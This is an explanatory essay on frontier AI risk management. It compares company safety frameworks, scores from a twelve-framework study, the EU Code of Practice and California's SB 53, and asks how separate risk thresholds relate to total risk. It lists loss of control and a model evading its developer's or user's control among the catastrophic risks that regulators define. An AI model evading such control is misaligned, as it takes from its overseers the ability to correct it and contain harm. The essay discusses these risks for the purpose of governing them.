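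OpenAI judged cyber risk on its own when it assessed Astra, one of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that internal tests and expert assessments led the company to conclude in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI didn't need to compare the cyber risk with the biological risk, or estimate how many attacks would follow, to reach this conclusion.

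A company that follows a precautionary "cannot rule out" rule also treats uncertainty differently from an analyst who calculates expected harm. If there were a 20% chance that a model had a dangerous ability, the analyst would multiply the extra harm by 0.2, while the company would prepare as if the model had the ability. Precaution makes sense when the harm could be irreversible, but it produces a decision about safeguards, which can't be added to an estimate of expected deaths.

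Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Stelling and colleagues note that the company associates them with a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. It gives no criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned AI because it considers its levels for that risk exploratory. It does consider evidence besides its models' test scores, such as how much AI has already sped up the company's own research.

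### Twelve frameworks compared

Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

None of the 12 companies defines the risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity. xAI comes fairly close for misuse, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But xAI gives no probability, so the threshold doesn't limit expected harm.

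Some companies do parts of the calculation. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high, though not for specific scenarios. NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but Stelling and colleagues found no apparent link between this formula and NVIDIA's risk scenarios. Including observability also means that the product is no longer expected harm.

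The study also found that companies don't provide everything an analyst would need to calculate a total. Almost no company commits to searching for kinds of risk nobody has identified yet, so the residual scenario is missing. No company sets a clear numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. In the invented example above, the second capability threshold depended on safeguards preventing 75% of the deaths. Without a figure like that, a company can't show that its safeguards keep the risk below a limit.

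Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards relative to their competitors'. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in the study, the company might weaken its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. This is the baseline problem from the earlier example of six equally capable models.

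Publishing a threshold in advance doesn't help much if the company can withdraw it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose cyber test results exceeded them. The final framework in August no longer included them. Stelling and colleagues caution that a change like this may reflect what a company has learned, but outsiders can't tell unless the company explains the change.

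The scores warrant some caution. They measure written commitments, so a company with careful practices but a short document can score badly. Most of the authors worked at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, third in the ranking. The criteria come from a risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the study. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and version 3 has since removed the company's commitment to pause development unilaterally. But readers can check whether a framework contains a probability, so the finding that probabilities are missing doesn't depend on how strictly anyone scored the documents.

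Companies may not be able to fix this by copying one another. A company that adopted all the best existing practices would score 75% on governance, such as board oversight and audits, but only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow existing governance practices, but that good methods for measuring AI risk may still have to be invented.

### The European code and the Californian law

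The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Koessler and colleagues consider such compute thresholds useful as a first filter, but too far removed from harm to be used for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Developers can show that they follow the rules by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025.

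The Code's chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For each risk, the company has to develop scenarios, model them with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may express the estimate in numbers or in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact". It then has to define measurable tiers of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.

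The Code also requires signatories to explain how they use the tiers to decide whether each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. They may proceed only if all of these risks are acceptable. This resembles the AI Act's two-part test for high-risk systems. In making this judgment, signatories must include a safety margin for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that underestimated its abilities, and safeguards that people circumvent. But the Code doesn't specify the size of the margin or a method for combining the four risks.

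A company that had derived its capability thresholds from risk thresholds could judge the overall risk quite easily. Suppose it had set each of the four thresholds at the level of ability where the model would add 2 expected deaths a year. A model below all four would add at most 8, which would leave 2 for unlisted scenarios and errors under an overall limit of 10. A company that set its thresholds only by judging which abilities seem dangerous has no risk estimates to add up, so it would have to judge the overall risk in some other way.

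California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, takes a different approach. It requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but leaves the choice of thresholds to them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

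- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" rule out adding up many smaller harms. If criminals used a model in 1,000 separate attacks that each killed 10 people, 10,000 people would die but no attack would meet the definition, although a single attack with 51 deaths could. There are practical reasons for such a rule, since a company can investigate one large event more easily than thousands of small ones, and other laws already cover ordinary crime. But a developer could fully follow its framework while the total harm from its model kept growing.

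The definition also includes no minimum probability. A 1 in 10 chance of 51 deaths is surely material, but the law doesn't specify whether a 1 in a million chance is. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. Vague commitments are harder to violate than precise ones, so companies have a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks.

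Companies may end up using the same thresholds for the Californian law and the European code. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet both. It describes the company's Preparedness Framework, which has three separate categories, as the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

### Separate limits or a judgment of the total

Nobody has settled how to decide whether the overall risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews each stage of the risk management process and identifies unresolved problems in the decision to accept a risk, among other stages. It sorts such problems into three kinds: missing scientific consensus, conflicts with established risk management, and failures to put agreed practices into effect.

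Judging the total seems to involve all three. Analysts don't agree on how to estimate the risk from loss of control, so they can't agree on a sum that includes it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, such as single-purpose software, which have far fewer ways to cause harm. Companies that have signed the Code have agreed to judge the overall risk, but the published frameworks contain little about how they would do it.

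Companies still have a good reason to keep separate thresholds. Suppose a company estimates 5 expected deaths a year from cyberattacks, correct to within a factor of 2, and 5 from loss of control, correct to within a factor of 100. The total of 10 could be as low as about 2.6 or as high as 510. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the second estimate, so a company that looked only at the total would lose the fairly good information in the first.

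With separate thresholds, developers also know which risk to reduce when they exceed one. For example, a company that exceeds a biological threshold can improve its filters for biological questions. Under an overall threshold, it would first have to find out which area was responsible. And if one area accounts for nearly all the risk, a limit on that area controls most of the total.

Adding up the separate thresholds could be misleading. Suppose two companies each allow 2 expected deaths a year in every risk area they cover. The first covers three areas, and the second covers those three plus harmful manipulation. The first would seem to accept 6 expected deaths a year and the second 8, yet the second is more careful because the first sets no limit on harm from manipulation.

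The main weakness of separate thresholds is that nobody is responsible for the combined risk. A model can stay just below every threshold, and one event, such as the theft of its weights, can increase the risk in every area at once. Companies could address this by keeping separate thresholds for release decisions and adding up rough risk estimates once or twice a year as a check. If even the low end of the total were above the overall limit, they would have to lower the capability thresholds or strengthen the safeguards. If only the high end were above it, they would know which estimate to improve first.
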